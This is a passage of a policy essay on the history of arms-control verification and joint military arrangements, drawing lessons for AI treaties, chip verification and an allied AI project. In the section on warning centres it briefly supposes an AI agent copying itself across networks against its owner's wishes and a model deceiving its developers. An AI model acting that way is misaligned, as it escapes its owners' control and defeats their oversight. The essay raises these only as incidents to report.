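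Daley takes from Gallagher's history the example of muffling a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how well it would work in a given kind of rock, or what other signs the digging would leave. Opponents of a test ban assumed conditions that favoured the cheat and said that any remaining possibility of cheating was too much. Supporters stressed how hard the method would be to carry out and what a cheat stood to lose.

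In *The politics of verification*, Van Der Vink and Paine (1993) found that technical arguments also served a political agenda in the 1980s. From 1982 to 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union renegotiated the inspection rules for two treaties limiting underground nuclear explosions, which both countries had observed since 1977 without ratifying. The talks did produce useful new procedures.

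Better sensors have not ended the dispute over banning all nuclear tests, which suggests that the dispute was not mainly technical. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a network of about 300 stations that detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. The test ban treaty that the network monitors opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force, because it needs ratification by 44 named countries and several have refused. The Reagan administration had said openly that a full ban was not a priority even if it could be verified.

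But in 1963 Foster thought the proposed system would miss explosions below one kiloton in granite and below ten to twenty kilotons in tuff, a soft volcanic rock. A government that cared about small tests therefore had reason to hesitate, whatever its politics.

### Living beside the factory

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that Soviet officials saw inspection without disarmament as little better than espionage. The INF Treaty of 1987 provided for both inspection and disarmament. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and by May 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American.

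Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* describes how short-notice inspections worked. The inspecting side gave at least 16 hours' warning but did not have to name the site until its team had landed. The host then had one hour to stop missiles leaving the site and nine hours to get the team there. Up to ten inspectors could stay for 24 hours and look into any building, vehicle or covered object big enough to hold a banned missile or its equipment.

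The limits on what inspectors could see were just as detailed. They could measure a missile or its canister from outside but not open it. Anything too small to contain a banned item was off limits. If inspectors wanted a photograph, their escorts took it with an instant camera that made two prints, one for each side. The treaty did not cover nuclear warheads, which the owner removed before inspectors watched the missile's destruction. Inspectors could record an ambiguity, but only governments could decide whether it was a violation.

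Quotas protected the host from constant disruption. Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. The Soviet Union had 130 sites open to inspection at the start, so the Americans could make short-notice visits to at most about 15 per cent of them in a year. Soviet commanders did not know which sites would be chosen, so every site had to be ready.

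The INF Treaty's most intrusive provision let each side station up to 30 people outside one of the other's missile plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains why the Americans needed this at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 km north-east of Moscow. The factory had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars, but the SS-25's second stage was 20 cm longer.

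The Americans could not enter the plant, but they weighed and measured large vehicles leaving it and used an X-ray machine to measure missiles inside their canisters. Eight times a year, they could choose a canister and have its end opened. Inspectors elsewhere used radiation detectors. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites these detectors as a way to tell the two missiles apart by the neutrons from their warheads.

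Soviet monitors did the same job at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The United States had no similar missile that could hide a banned one, and chose the plant for reciprocity. Soviet monitors therefore had much less to find, but Moscow could present the arrangement as one between equals.

Across the INF Treaty and the two later treaties on long-range weapons, Baker finds only one allegation of serious secret cheating. The United States accused Russia of developing and testing a banned missile, and left the INF Treaty in 2019. American intelligence found the missile. Inspectors had no chance to find it, because their right to visit had ended in 2001 and had never extended to undeclared sites. According to NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear threats, Washington had raised concerns since at least 2013, so six years of complaints did not bring Russia back into compliance.

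### Counting long-range warheads

START I, signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010, let the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, inspect each other's long-range missiles and bombers, on which both sides rely for deterrence. Each side told the other where it kept these weapons and updated the list as it moved or scrapped them. Detailed lists make lying harder because a visit to one base can reveal a false count there, while a false national total is difficult to disprove. The INF Treaty and the two START treaties allowed between 10 and 28 inspections a year.

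START I credited each type of missile with a fixed number of warheads. Under New START, inspectors instead counted the warheads actually on a missile, which brought them much closer to its most secret part. The host country opened the missile's front end and laid a soft cover over the contents, so inspectors could count the shapes underneath without seeing the warheads' design.

Some provisions had little to do with verification. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, thought the new counting method had made data from missile flight tests unnecessary. Some senators wanted the data anyway because it had been important to START I, and the treaty provides for sharing it.

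Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012) reports that when the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine all acquired the right to inspect American sites under START I, although Russians made most of the visits. In a crisis, however, either side could suspend nearly the whole inspection system while it dispersed its forces, since neither would let inspectors follow weapons that it was trying to hide from attack.

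New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia formally halted them in August 2022. According to Ritter (2022), a critic of American arms control policy, Russia complained that Washington demanded access to Russian sites while denying Russians access to American ones. Russia suspended its participation in the whole treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

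When New START expired, the United States and Russia lost the right to inspect each other's long-range nuclear forces and to receive lists of them. Both still have satellites, but the treaty's ban on interfering with them lapsed too. By then the two sides had gone almost six years without inspections, during which the treaty's warhead limits had depended on intelligence and self-restraint.

### Nuclear safeguards before and after Iraq

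The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divided its members into five nuclear powers and non-nuclear states. The non-nuclear states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their nuclear material. They worried that inspection would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear powers volunteered to admit inspectors to their own commercial plants.

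Under the standard agreement, each state declares its nuclear material and the IAEA checks the accounts. Inspectors count and weigh containers, take samples, attach seals and install cameras. They return monthly, quarterly or yearly, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a bomb. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion large enough for a weapon.

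The agency can get such odds by checking only a sample. If a store holds 100 containers and the operator has taken material from ten, inspectors who open 20 at random have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten. No state is known to have diverted a bomb's worth of material from a site under these safeguards. Some critics want a stricter target, because they think a bomb needs as little as an eighth of the amount the agency looks for.

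Sampling works only on what a state has declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme partly in buildings next to those that inspectors were visiting, and it was close to building a bomb when the 1991 Gulf War exposed the work. Inspectors under the same kind of agreement also missed secret plants in Iran, Libya and Syria. In North Korea, however, their first visits showed that the government had separated more plutonium than it admitted, though the diplomacy that followed failed to stop the programme.

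Baker collects several explanations for why the negotiators left this gap. They expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, thought most countries could not build a complete fuel cycle alone, and knew of no good way for the IAEA to search for hidden plants. They also thought governments would refuse wider access. According to an IAEA history, short-notice inspections would at first have seemed "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty".

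After Iraq, governments accepted more intrusive inspections under the Additional Protocol, agreed in 1997. It requires a state to report on its uranium mines, centrifuge factories and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to wipe surfaces almost anywhere in the country and test the samples for traces of uranium or plutonium. A state that says it cannot grant access has to try to satisfy the agency at a nearby location or in some other way.

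Samples of this kind revealed uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran, but Iran's limited cooperation kept the IAEA from learning exactly what had happened there. The IAEA still depends on national intelligence agencies to suggest where to look. It can also be slow. According to its report for 2021, it had not finished checking for undeclared activity in 60 of the 132 states with a protocol in force. No secret fuel plant is known to have escaped detection under the protocol, but apparently no state has tried to build one while subject to it, so the protocol has hardly been tested.

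### The challenge nobody has made

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, has about 100 inspectors. By 2023, member states had destroyed all their declared chemical weapons under OPCW supervision. For undeclared weapons, the convention relies on challenge inspections, which no government has ever requested.

NDU Press (2018) faults the procedure for challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW's Executive Council can block a request by a three-quarters majority. If it doesn't, the accused country can still refuse to let the team in. Refusal would break the convention, but the OPCW cannot force entry.

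The voting rule for chemical inspections is probably not the main obstacle, because it favours the accuser. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of council members vote against it. The comprehensive nuclear test ban, if it came into force, would instead require 30 of 51 council members to vote for an inspection.

A better explanation is that governments do not challenge a suspect whose patron is a great power, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), a paper from the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament institute at Uppsala University. Syria, an ally of Russia, joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up a declared stockpile. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017, yet no member demanded a challenge inspection. An accuser also has to name a specific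 site, which may reveal its intelligence sources, and looks foolish if inspectors find nothing.

The convention makes such a visit easier for an innocent host to bear. Under "managed access", the host has up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to let it into the suspected site. The host may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and ask inspectors to pick a sample of rooms instead of seeing them all. If it keeps something closed, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that nothing banned is there.

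The inspected state could also use the four and a half days to remove evidence. Negotiators could accept this partly because chemical agents and their breakdown products tend to leave traces, so a team with sampling equipment might still find evidence in a cleaned room. A violation that left no residue would be much easier to hide under the same rules.

### Biology without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. When anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, Western governments suspected a leak from a weapons plant, but Moscow blamed bad meat. Nobody had the right to inspect the site, and the leak was confirmed only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

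The superpowers had little prospect of agreeing on inspectors in 1972, and satellites could not replace them. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later spent years negotiating a protocol with inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Daley mentions disputes over commercial secrets, research on defence against biological weapons, and export controls. These were harder to settle because fermenters serve both industry and weapons programmes, and a laboratory that studies defences needs some of the same organisms as one that makes weapons.

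Inspectors would at least have had a reason to visit Sverdlovsk. It is less clear whether they would have found the wider Soviet programme, because staff who were warned of an inspection could have cleaned the fermenters before the team arrived.

### Search warrants and presidential refusals

A government that signs an inspection treaty may still lack the legal power to open a private factory to inspectors. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as individuals from unreasonable searches. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a host country to give the greatest access it can, taking into account its constitutional duties on searches and property.

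The 1998 American law that puts the convention into effect goes further. Officials need an administrative warrant from a judge if an owner refuses a routine inspection, and a criminal search warrant if the owner refuses a challenge inspection. A criminal search warrant requires probable cause to believe that officials will find evidence of a crime. A foreign government's suspicion might not meet that standard, especially if its evidence came from a spy it would not name.

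The same law lets the president deny any inspection that may threaten national security. The convention contains no such exception, so using this power would put the United States in breach. Congress also barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. Each measure reassures Americans, but any other member could claim the same protection for a site it wanted to hide.

Several other governments also doubted that their constitutions would let them admit the IAEA to any building it chose under the Additional Protocol, so the negotiators qualified the right of access. The American version of the protocol also excludes activities of direct national security significance. Private companies own most of the large American data centres, so an AI treaty would raise the same questions about warrants and would need domestic legislation before inspections could begin.

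### Baker's case for qualified optimism

Baker wrote the 2023 study mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. It uses treaty texts, negotiating histories and the known record of violations to list governments' objections to nuclear inspection. For each objection likely to arise over AI, Baker then checks whether some nuclear agreement overcame one at least as serious. Baker considers only rules on training large models with specialised chips, and assumes the chips would contain mechanisms to help with verification.

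Secrecy is the first problem, and nuclear arms control offers precedents for handling it. An AI treaty might require countries to disclose where their data centres are, as the superpowers did with their nuclear missile bases. Inspectors would work close to valuable secrets, as IAEA inspectors already do near centrifuges. Under New START, soft covers hid the design of American warheads while Russian inspectors stood beside them.

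Baker roughly estimates that inspecting chips would directly cost no more than what states already accept for nuclear safeguards, on which the IAEA spent about $150 million in 2022. Legal and cultural resistance to inspections weakened with practice. The IAEA began with research reactors and later took on whole countries, and the superpowers tried inspections on medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

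To prepare, engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing what runs on them, and governments would have to set up a modest inspection system early, with powers they could extend without a new treaty. The need for extendable powers is a lesson from the IAEA, which could adopt new techniques quickly under its existing agreements after 1991 but needed each country's consent for the Additional Protocol.

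The historical record supports this optimism less firmly than it first appears to. Baker reports that the strongest inspection system of each kind has had no known major failure, but also that they have faced few serious attempts to cheat. The public may never hear of a successful violation. Governments adopted the strongest safeguards because weaker ones had failed in Iraq, where a war happened to reveal the failure in time. They might not get the chance to correct a similar failure if it involved an AI system that gave its owner a decisive lead.

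Baker treats the obstacles separately, whereas Daley expects them to reinforce each other. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more access and increases the fear of spying. The test-ban talks partly followed this pattern. Governments later ended it partly by having scientists from many countries test detection methods together, but that work took two decades.

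### Counting inspection clauses

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification. The score combines the number of inspection mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of inspectors, whether inspections start automatically, protection for satellites and other national technical means, and how much of a weapon's life cycle the checks cover. The paper came out of a two-day event in April 2026, to which the Alva Myrdal Centre invited about 60 specialists and students to analyse its database of arms control agreements.

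Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than agreements on low-risk weapons, though there were large exceptions.

| Agreement | Score | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 | Ran its full term, to 2009 |
| New START | 56.84 | No inspections after early 2020, expired in 2026 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 | United States withdrew in 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 | United States withdrew in 2018 |
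| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 36.47 | United States left in 2020, Russia in 2021 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | In force, despite large Soviet violations |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 | In force |
| Seabed Treaty (no nuclear weapons on the sea floor) | 13.82 | In force |

All five of the highest-scoring agreements in the table have expired or lost the United States as a member, while the three lowest-scoring remain in force. States demand strong inspection for weapons they care about, and they are most tempted to leave agreements that limit those weapons. They had much less reason to leave a ban on putting bombs on the sea floor. Strong inspection therefore probably did not cause the expiries and withdrawals.

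Wan and colleagues attribute the exceptions to politics. The superpowers could demand thorough inspection of each other because they had similar forces and fears. The exact scores deserve little weight because they depend on how much the team chose to count each feature. The number of mechanisms and the depth of access count the most. The scores are also based on what a treaty allows, so New START ranks second even though nobody carried out an inspection in its last years.

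*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examined who carries out inspections under 99 verification mechanisms from treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. In treaties with more members, an international body carried out the inspections in almost half the cases. Such bodies also held 9 of the 13 powers to carry out challenge inspections. The 99 mechanisms are not independent cases, because several often come from one treaty. A power granted by a treaty may also never be used, as the Chemical Weapons Convention shows.

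The teams draw different conclusions for AI. Chennery and colleagues would start with governments overseeing laboratories under bilateral arrangements, and build an international inspectorate later. Wan and colleagues expect reporting requirements to be more practical than deep access to models and training data. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international body that monitors continuously and sends inspectors when it detects something unusual. They found that international bodies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other do.

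Recruiting inspectors for such a body would be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The inspectors would also have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which is harder than identifying sarin, and revise their methods every year or two as the technology changed.

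Their most useful proposal addresses the fact that challenge inspections have gone unused. An unusual pattern of computing would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to strain relations by accusing another. A host willing to break the treaty could still refuse to let inspectors in.

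## Shared commands, pooled forces and joint warning centres

Inspectors can confirm that a rival is keeping an agreement today, but the rival still commands its own forces and can use them if it changes its mind. Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* proposes that states remove that danger through joint military arrangements, leading eventually to an integrated security system. Governments have tried several such arrangements since 1945. Allies have shared a command for decades, though each can still refuse to fight. Rivals have cooperated much less, and their most successful arrangement came about when one of them could not afford to look after its own weapons.

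### What NATO members keep

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is an alliance of 32 European and North American countries with an integrated military command. Officers from the member states staff its permanent headquarters, and the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who has always been an American, runs its operations. But NATO's *Troop contributions* (2025) explains that the alliance has no armed forces of its own, only some specialised equipment such as surveillance aircraft. When the members approve an operation, military planners list what they need, and each government decides what to contribute.

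Governments also decide how much control to hand over. According to NATO's *Military organisation and structures* (2025), the rules for transferring forces to a NATO commander can differ from country to country. A government may attach "caveats", which limit where its troops can go or what they can do. *NATO at War* (2014) argues that in Afghanistan, caveats, together with shortages of troops and equipment, eased pressure on insurgents and forced the United States to nearly double its deployment in 2009.

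A NATO member therefore gives up some secrecy and day-to-day command of the forces it lends. It keeps its veto, because the alliance decides by consensus, and it can take its forces back. The United States used part of this freedom in May 2026, when it told its allies that it would commit fewer forces to NATO in a crisis (Daily Sabah, *Other NATO countries filling crisis forces void left by US*, 2026). TVP World's *US NATO force cuts take effect, Rutte says* adds that the change affected planning assumptions and did not withdraw American troops from Europe. Three months earlier, NATO (2026) had announced that Europeans would lead all three headquarters that direct operations in a crisis, while the United States would lead the land, air and sea commands and keep the top post.

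### France's departure and return

France tested the right to leave NATO's integrated command. According to *France and NATO* (Vaïsse, 2009), President Charles de Gaulle objected to the command because he thought it made France subordinate to the United States, might drag the country into other countries' wars, such as Vietnam, and weakened the French public's will to defend itself. France withdrew its Mediterranean fleet from the command in 1959 and its Atlantic naval forces in 1963.

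De Gaulle announced the final break at a press conference on 21 February 1966 and wrote to President Lyndon Johnson on 7 March, according to CVCE's *France and NATO*. The letter, quoted in Prospect's *The way we were*, complained that allied troops on French soil and allied use of French airspace diminished French sovereignty. French land and air forces in Germany left NATO command, and two allied headquarters had to leave France.

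France remained a member of the alliance. In August 1967 French and NATO commanders agreed on how their forces would cooperate, with French troops strictly under national command. The other members stayed together, and Vaïsse thinks the alliance came out of the crisis stronger because the Americans could now push through a new strategy that France had opposed.

France took much longer to return than it had to leave. President Jacques Chirac put France back on NATO's military committee in 1995 but decided in 1997 not to rejoin the integrated command, after the United States refused to let French, Italian and Spanish officers take turns running the southern command. France rejoined in 2009, with assurances that it would keep control of its own decisions, particularly over nuclear weapons. By then the Cold War was over, most American troops had left Europe and members could choose how far to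 take part, so the integrated command required much less of France than it had when de Gaulle withdrew.

The allies could tolerate France's departure from NATO's integrated command because French forces remained available to help defend Western Europe against the Soviet Union. A rival that left a joint command would take home forces that it might use against its former partners. The right to withdraw, which makes shared command acceptable to allies, would give a rival a legal route to breakout.

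### The European army that France proposed and rejected

The European Defence Community would have gone much further than NATO in pooling forces. The French prime minister René Pleven proposed a European army in October 1950, after the outbreak of the Korean War made German rearmament seem urgent. West Germany would supply soldiers without having its own army. In May 1952, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty to create the Community.

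Under the treaty translated in the US Senate's *European Defense Community Treaty* (1952), member states would have given up their national armed forces except for listed purposes, chiefly defending overseas territories, carrying out certain international missions and guarding the head of state. They could also keep police. All other troops would wear a common uniform and be funded from a common budget. A nine-member Commissariat, with at most two members from any country, would run the army by majority vote, and its members could not take instructions from a government. In wartime, NATO's supreme commander would have full powers over the troops. A government facing serious unrest at home would have to ask the Commissariat to hand back some of its own soldiers.

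Four of the six signatories ratified the EDC Treaty. CVCE's *The refusal to ratify the EDC Treaty* describes how the French prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, tried and failed to make it less supranational, then declined to stake his government on it. Time's *France* reported that Édouard Herriot, a former prime minister, told the French National Assembly that the treaty "would be the end of France". On 30 August 1954 the Assembly voted by 319 to 264 to postpone the debate, which killed the treaty.

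The historian Mourlon-Druol gives three reasons for the vote. Stalin had died and the Korean War had ended, so a Soviet attack seemed less likely than in 1950. Elections in 1951 had strengthened the Gaullists and Communists, who opposed a European army. West German negotiators had removed the terms that discriminated against their country, such as the one denying it its own defence ministry. France therefore stood to lose its army without getting the control over Germany that had made the idea attractive. West Germany soon joined NATO and rearmed anyway, gaining more than the rejected treaty would have given it.

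Even friendly governments considered merging their armies only when they were frightened, and the fear had faded by the time of the French vote four years later. This is evidence against Gubrud's hope that states would build a common security system in quiet times, before a race began.

The idea has recently returned. In Verfassungsblog's *Reviving the EDC Treaty is Legally Feasible* (2026), the lawyers Federico Fabbrini, Niels Kirst and Franz Mayer argue that the signatories never formally abandoned the treaty, so Italy and France could still ratify it. Members of both houses of the Italian parliament have introduced bills to ratify it. Robert Schütze objects that a ruling by Germany's constitutional court would now prevent Germany from taking part. Fabbrini and colleagues accept that France is wary of putting its forces under an American general, and suggest appointing a French one.

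### What rivals have offered each other

Washington and Moscow have discussed at least five joint arrangements. They differ widely in how much each side would have given up.

| Arrangement | What the United States would give up | What the Soviet Union or Russia would give up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces for the UN Security Council (1945) | Sole command of the forces it promised | The same | No agreement on contributions |
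| McCloy-Zorin principles (1961) | Nuclear weapons, most other forces, closed territory | The same | Agreed in principle, no treaty |
| Shared missile defence (1980s) | Secrecy about its most advanced defence research | Its objection to American defences | Soviet Union did not believe the offer |
| Joint Data Exchange Center (2000) | Some secrecy about its warning systems | The same, with American officers working in Moscow | Signed, never opened |
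| Cooperative Threat Reduction (1991) | Money, but few prerogatives | Secrecy and closed territory at some weapons sites | Thousands of weapons put out of use |

### Forces for the Security Council

The founders of the United Nations wanted the Security Council to be able to enforce its decisions. The Charter allows it to do so without armed force, such as by cutting economic relations, or through "action by air, sea or land forces". Under Article 43, members promised to make troops, facilities and rights of passage available to the Council through special agreements. Military chiefs from the five permanent members met to settle the principles for these forces.

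The chiefs reported in 1947 that they disagreed on much of the plan. According to the United Nations, the Security Council provisionally adopted the articles they had agreed on. It then failed to agree on what the permanent members should contribute and never considered the remaining disputes. The Soviet Union wanted all five permanent members to supply equal forces of each type. The other four preferred contributions of comparable overall value, so that a country with a large navy could send ships and one with a large army could send troops.

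Equal contributions would have kept the force small. If the five permanent members could spare 1,000, 500, 300, 100 and 50 bombers, they could offer 1,950 in total, but only 250 if each had to match the smallest contribution. This suited the Soviet Union, which feared that a large UN air force would in practice be an American one. It also wanted each country's contingent to stay at home until the Council called on it and to return soon afterwards, so that the United States could not use the UN as a reason to keep bases abroad.

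Geib finds that concern for national sovereignty was central to both countries' attitudes to an international force. Yet little sovereignty was at risk, because each permanent member could veto any use of the force, so it could never have fought one of them. The five still could not agree on its size, and no state has ever concluded an Article 43 agreement. UN peacekeeping missions rely on troops that governments volunteer for each mission, much as NATO operations do.

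### Disarmament with a peace force

In September 1961, a month after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, the American negotiator John McCloy and his Soviet counterpart Valerian Zorin published a joint statement on disarmament. Its principles were more radical than anything in the Baruch Plan. States would disarm in stages until they had only the non-nuclear forces they needed to keep order at home, plus agreed contributions to a UN peace force. Each stage would have a time limit and leave neither side at a disadvantage. International inspectors would have "unrestricted access without veto" to every place they needed to check. The UN General Assembly welcomed the statement that December.

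McCloy and Zorin had left out one sentence because they could not agree on it. The United States wanted inspectors to check the weapons each side kept, as well as those it destroyed. If a country says it has 1,000 missiles and destroys 300 in front of inspectors, it should have 700 left, but it may have started with 2,000. Zorin replied that checking the remaining weapons while countries were still armed would amount to legalised espionage. The same problem would arise if states agreed to dismantle AI chips, because inspectors could watch 100,000 of them being shredded and still not know how many were left.

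The peace force would have had to be stronger than any of the disarmed states it protected, so whoever commanded it would have had enormous power. The Soviet Union's 1962 draft treaty proposed dividing command equally among Western, communist and neutral countries. This would have protected each bloc from the others but might have left the force unable to act. Negotiations continued for several years without producing a treaty. The US and Soviet governments both had good propaganda reasons to endorse total disarmament, so their signatures are weak evidence that either would have disarmed.

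### Reagan's offer to share missile defences

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, into defences that could shoot down nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders feared that a working shield would leave the United States freer to strike first. Reagan repeatedly offered to share the technology, and seems to have meant it.

Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe Ronald Reagan's offer to share missile defences. At their summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, he pointed out that the United States would not even sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment, machine tools or milking machines. He said that sharing the defences would be a second American revolution. Gorbachev wanted to confine the research to laboratories for ten years, Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

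Gorbachev had other reasons to doubt Reagan's offer to share missile defences. The Soviet Union would have had to drop its objections at once in return for technology that might be ready decades later, under a president who had made no such promise. Sharing a working defence would also have been risky, because anyone who knows exactly how it works can look for ways to defeat it, so American commanders would have had good reason to oppose the transfer. In 1992, when the two countries were no longer enemies, Boris Yeltsin proposed a joint system to protect the whole world. Officials discussed it, but the Clinton administration did not pursue it.

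### The warning centre that never opened

A shared warning centre looks like the easiest joint arrangement for rivals to accept. Russia and the United States each use radars and satellites to watch for missile launches, and a false alarm on either side could start a nuclear war. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway and thought it might be an American missile. Norway had announced the launch, but the operators had not received the notice. The alarm reached President Yeltsin before Russian officers concluded that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

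In 1998 Yeltsin and Bill Clinton agreed to exchange warning data. American and Russian officers first worked together at a temporary centre in Colorado over the new year of 2000, when people feared that a date error might disrupt computers. That June, Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed a memorandum to set up a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Officers from both countries were to sit side by side there, compare the launches their systems had detected and clear up anything ambiguous.

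The permanent centre never opened. The two governments argued over whether Russia could tax the American equipment and who would pay for any damage, and as relations worsened they had little reason to settle either dispute. Each side would have given up very little sovereignty, and both presidents wanted the centre. The temporary centre probably succeeded because it had a deadline that nobody could move. The permanent one had no deadline, so officials could keep postponing it without obvious consequences.

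### Paying a former rival to disarm

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its nuclear weapons were spread across four new countries that had little money to guard or dismantle them. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to pay for the work through what became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme. American contractors supplied cranes, cutting equipment, secure railcars and storage sites, and American officials could visit to check how the recipients were using them.

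By the end of 2012, according to a running count kept by Lugar's office, the programme had helped to deactivate more than 7,600 strategic warheads, which means removing them from their missiles or bombers but not destroying them. It had also helped to destroy about 900 land-based long-range missiles, nearly 700 submarine-launched missiles, almost 500 silos, 155 bombers and 33 submarines. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up all the nuclear weapons on their territory.

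Russia accepted American visitors because it needed the money and had already agreed under START I to destroy many of these weapons. It still kept its most sensitive work closed to them. The United States helped pay for a large store at Mayak, in the Urals, for plutonium from dismantled warheads, but the two governments never agreed on how Americans could confirm what Russia put there. By 2012 Russia could fund the work itself and objected to terms that protected American contractors from liability. It let the original agreement expire in 2013 and ended most of the remaining joint security work at the end of 2014.

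The programme reduced the danger of theft and removed more weapons than many treaties have. The recipient opened its sites in return for money, during an upheaval that had made it unusually willing to do so. This fits Vaynman's finding that intrusive monitoring tends to follow such upheavals. China in 2026 is not short of money and has no collapsing arsenal to guard, so American payments would buy much less access there.

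### Warning, custody and defence for AI

The closest AI equivalent of the Moscow centre would be an office where rival governments compare reports of dangerous systems, such as an AI agent copying itself across computer networks against its owner's wishes. A channel for reporting AI incidents, like the one discussed in the US-China talks, would be a smaller step. Both sides can see a missile launch with their own satellites, but if a model deceives its developers inside a laboratory, only the developers may know. A joint office could therefore help most with incidents that have already spread to outside networks. For those still inside a laboratory, it would depend on companies telling their governments and on governments then reporting their own failures.

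Allies have held nuclear weapons in joint custody before. Between 1959 and 1963, Britain hosted 60 American Thor nuclear missiles under a "dual key" system. British crews operated them, but an American officer held the key that armed the warhead, so neither government could fire one alone. France refused to let the United States keep nuclear weapons for American aircraft on French soil, partly because de Gaulle wanted complete control of France's defence.

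Chips in a data centre could work in a similar way. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes chips with built-in locks that would enforce the kind of shared veto over training runs that Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss. The host country could still seize the building and try to break the locks. Britain was never likely to seize American warheads, but the United States and China would each have to plan for the other seizing the chips.

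A common defence against AI-enabled attack might begin with software. Many countries use the same operating systems and network equipment, so a flaw in one product endangers them all. Rivals could use AI to find such flaws and tell each other before publishing the repairs. But intelligence agencies would have to give up flaws they were already using. Gorbachev worried that the United States would never hand over its defences, and a government sharing software flaws would also have to worry that its rival would exploit them before everyone had installed the repairs.

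Rivals would find it easier to share defences against third parties. A tool that blocks criminals or terrorists from using AI to design a pathogen does little to weaken another great power's ability to retaliate, so sharing it is less risky. Sharing defences against each other's best systems would raise the same problem as at Reykjavik.

### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a joint AI project led by the United States. Its members would be leading Western companies and American allies such as Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and several European countries. They would pool money and chips to build the largest computing clusters and train the most advanced models. Belfield thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, because the technology has too many military uses and the risk of theft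 is too high.

Belfield expects the AI project to resemble the F-35 fighter programme more than CERN. The United States leads the F-35 programme and gets the most advanced capabilities first, while allies receive work and access according to what they pay. In the AI project, Washington would make the final decisions and would notify or consult its allies, who would have no formal vote. The clusters would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies.

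The plan has five phases.

1. The governments agree on a pilot project and order the next generation of chips in advance.
2. They build a cluster and train one leading model, with thorough safety tests.
3. If that goes well, they invest more in each new generation.
4. They absorb the remaining private and national projects, mainly by giving the partnership first call on the best chips, and perhaps eventually the only call.
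5. They negotiate monitoring agreements with adversaries.

Cost is one reason for allies to share. Belfield estimates that by 2030 a training run of 10^29 FLOP might need tens of millions of advanced chips, five gigawatts of power and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Another reason is that allies control supplies the United States needs, including chip-making machines from the Netherlands and the factories in Taiwan that make the best chips.

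This gives them leverage that the partnership's rules would not. France could take its own divisions home in 1966, but an ally that left the AI project would leave behind the cluster it had helped pay for. A country that makes essential equipment could still threaten to withhold the next shipment. Belfield also considers whether the allies could build a rival project without the United States, but thinks this would be a poor second best because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection against China.

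Belfield ranks the partnership against a purely private project and a purely American government one. It comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse, second for security against theft, and last for feasibility. Belfield offers these broad judgements as a contribution to the debate, not as a way to settle it. They compare only Western projects, so ranking first for peacefulness means that the partnership would alarm China less than a purely American project would. The ranking does not address whether the partnership would alarm China less than a negotiated limit on both countries.

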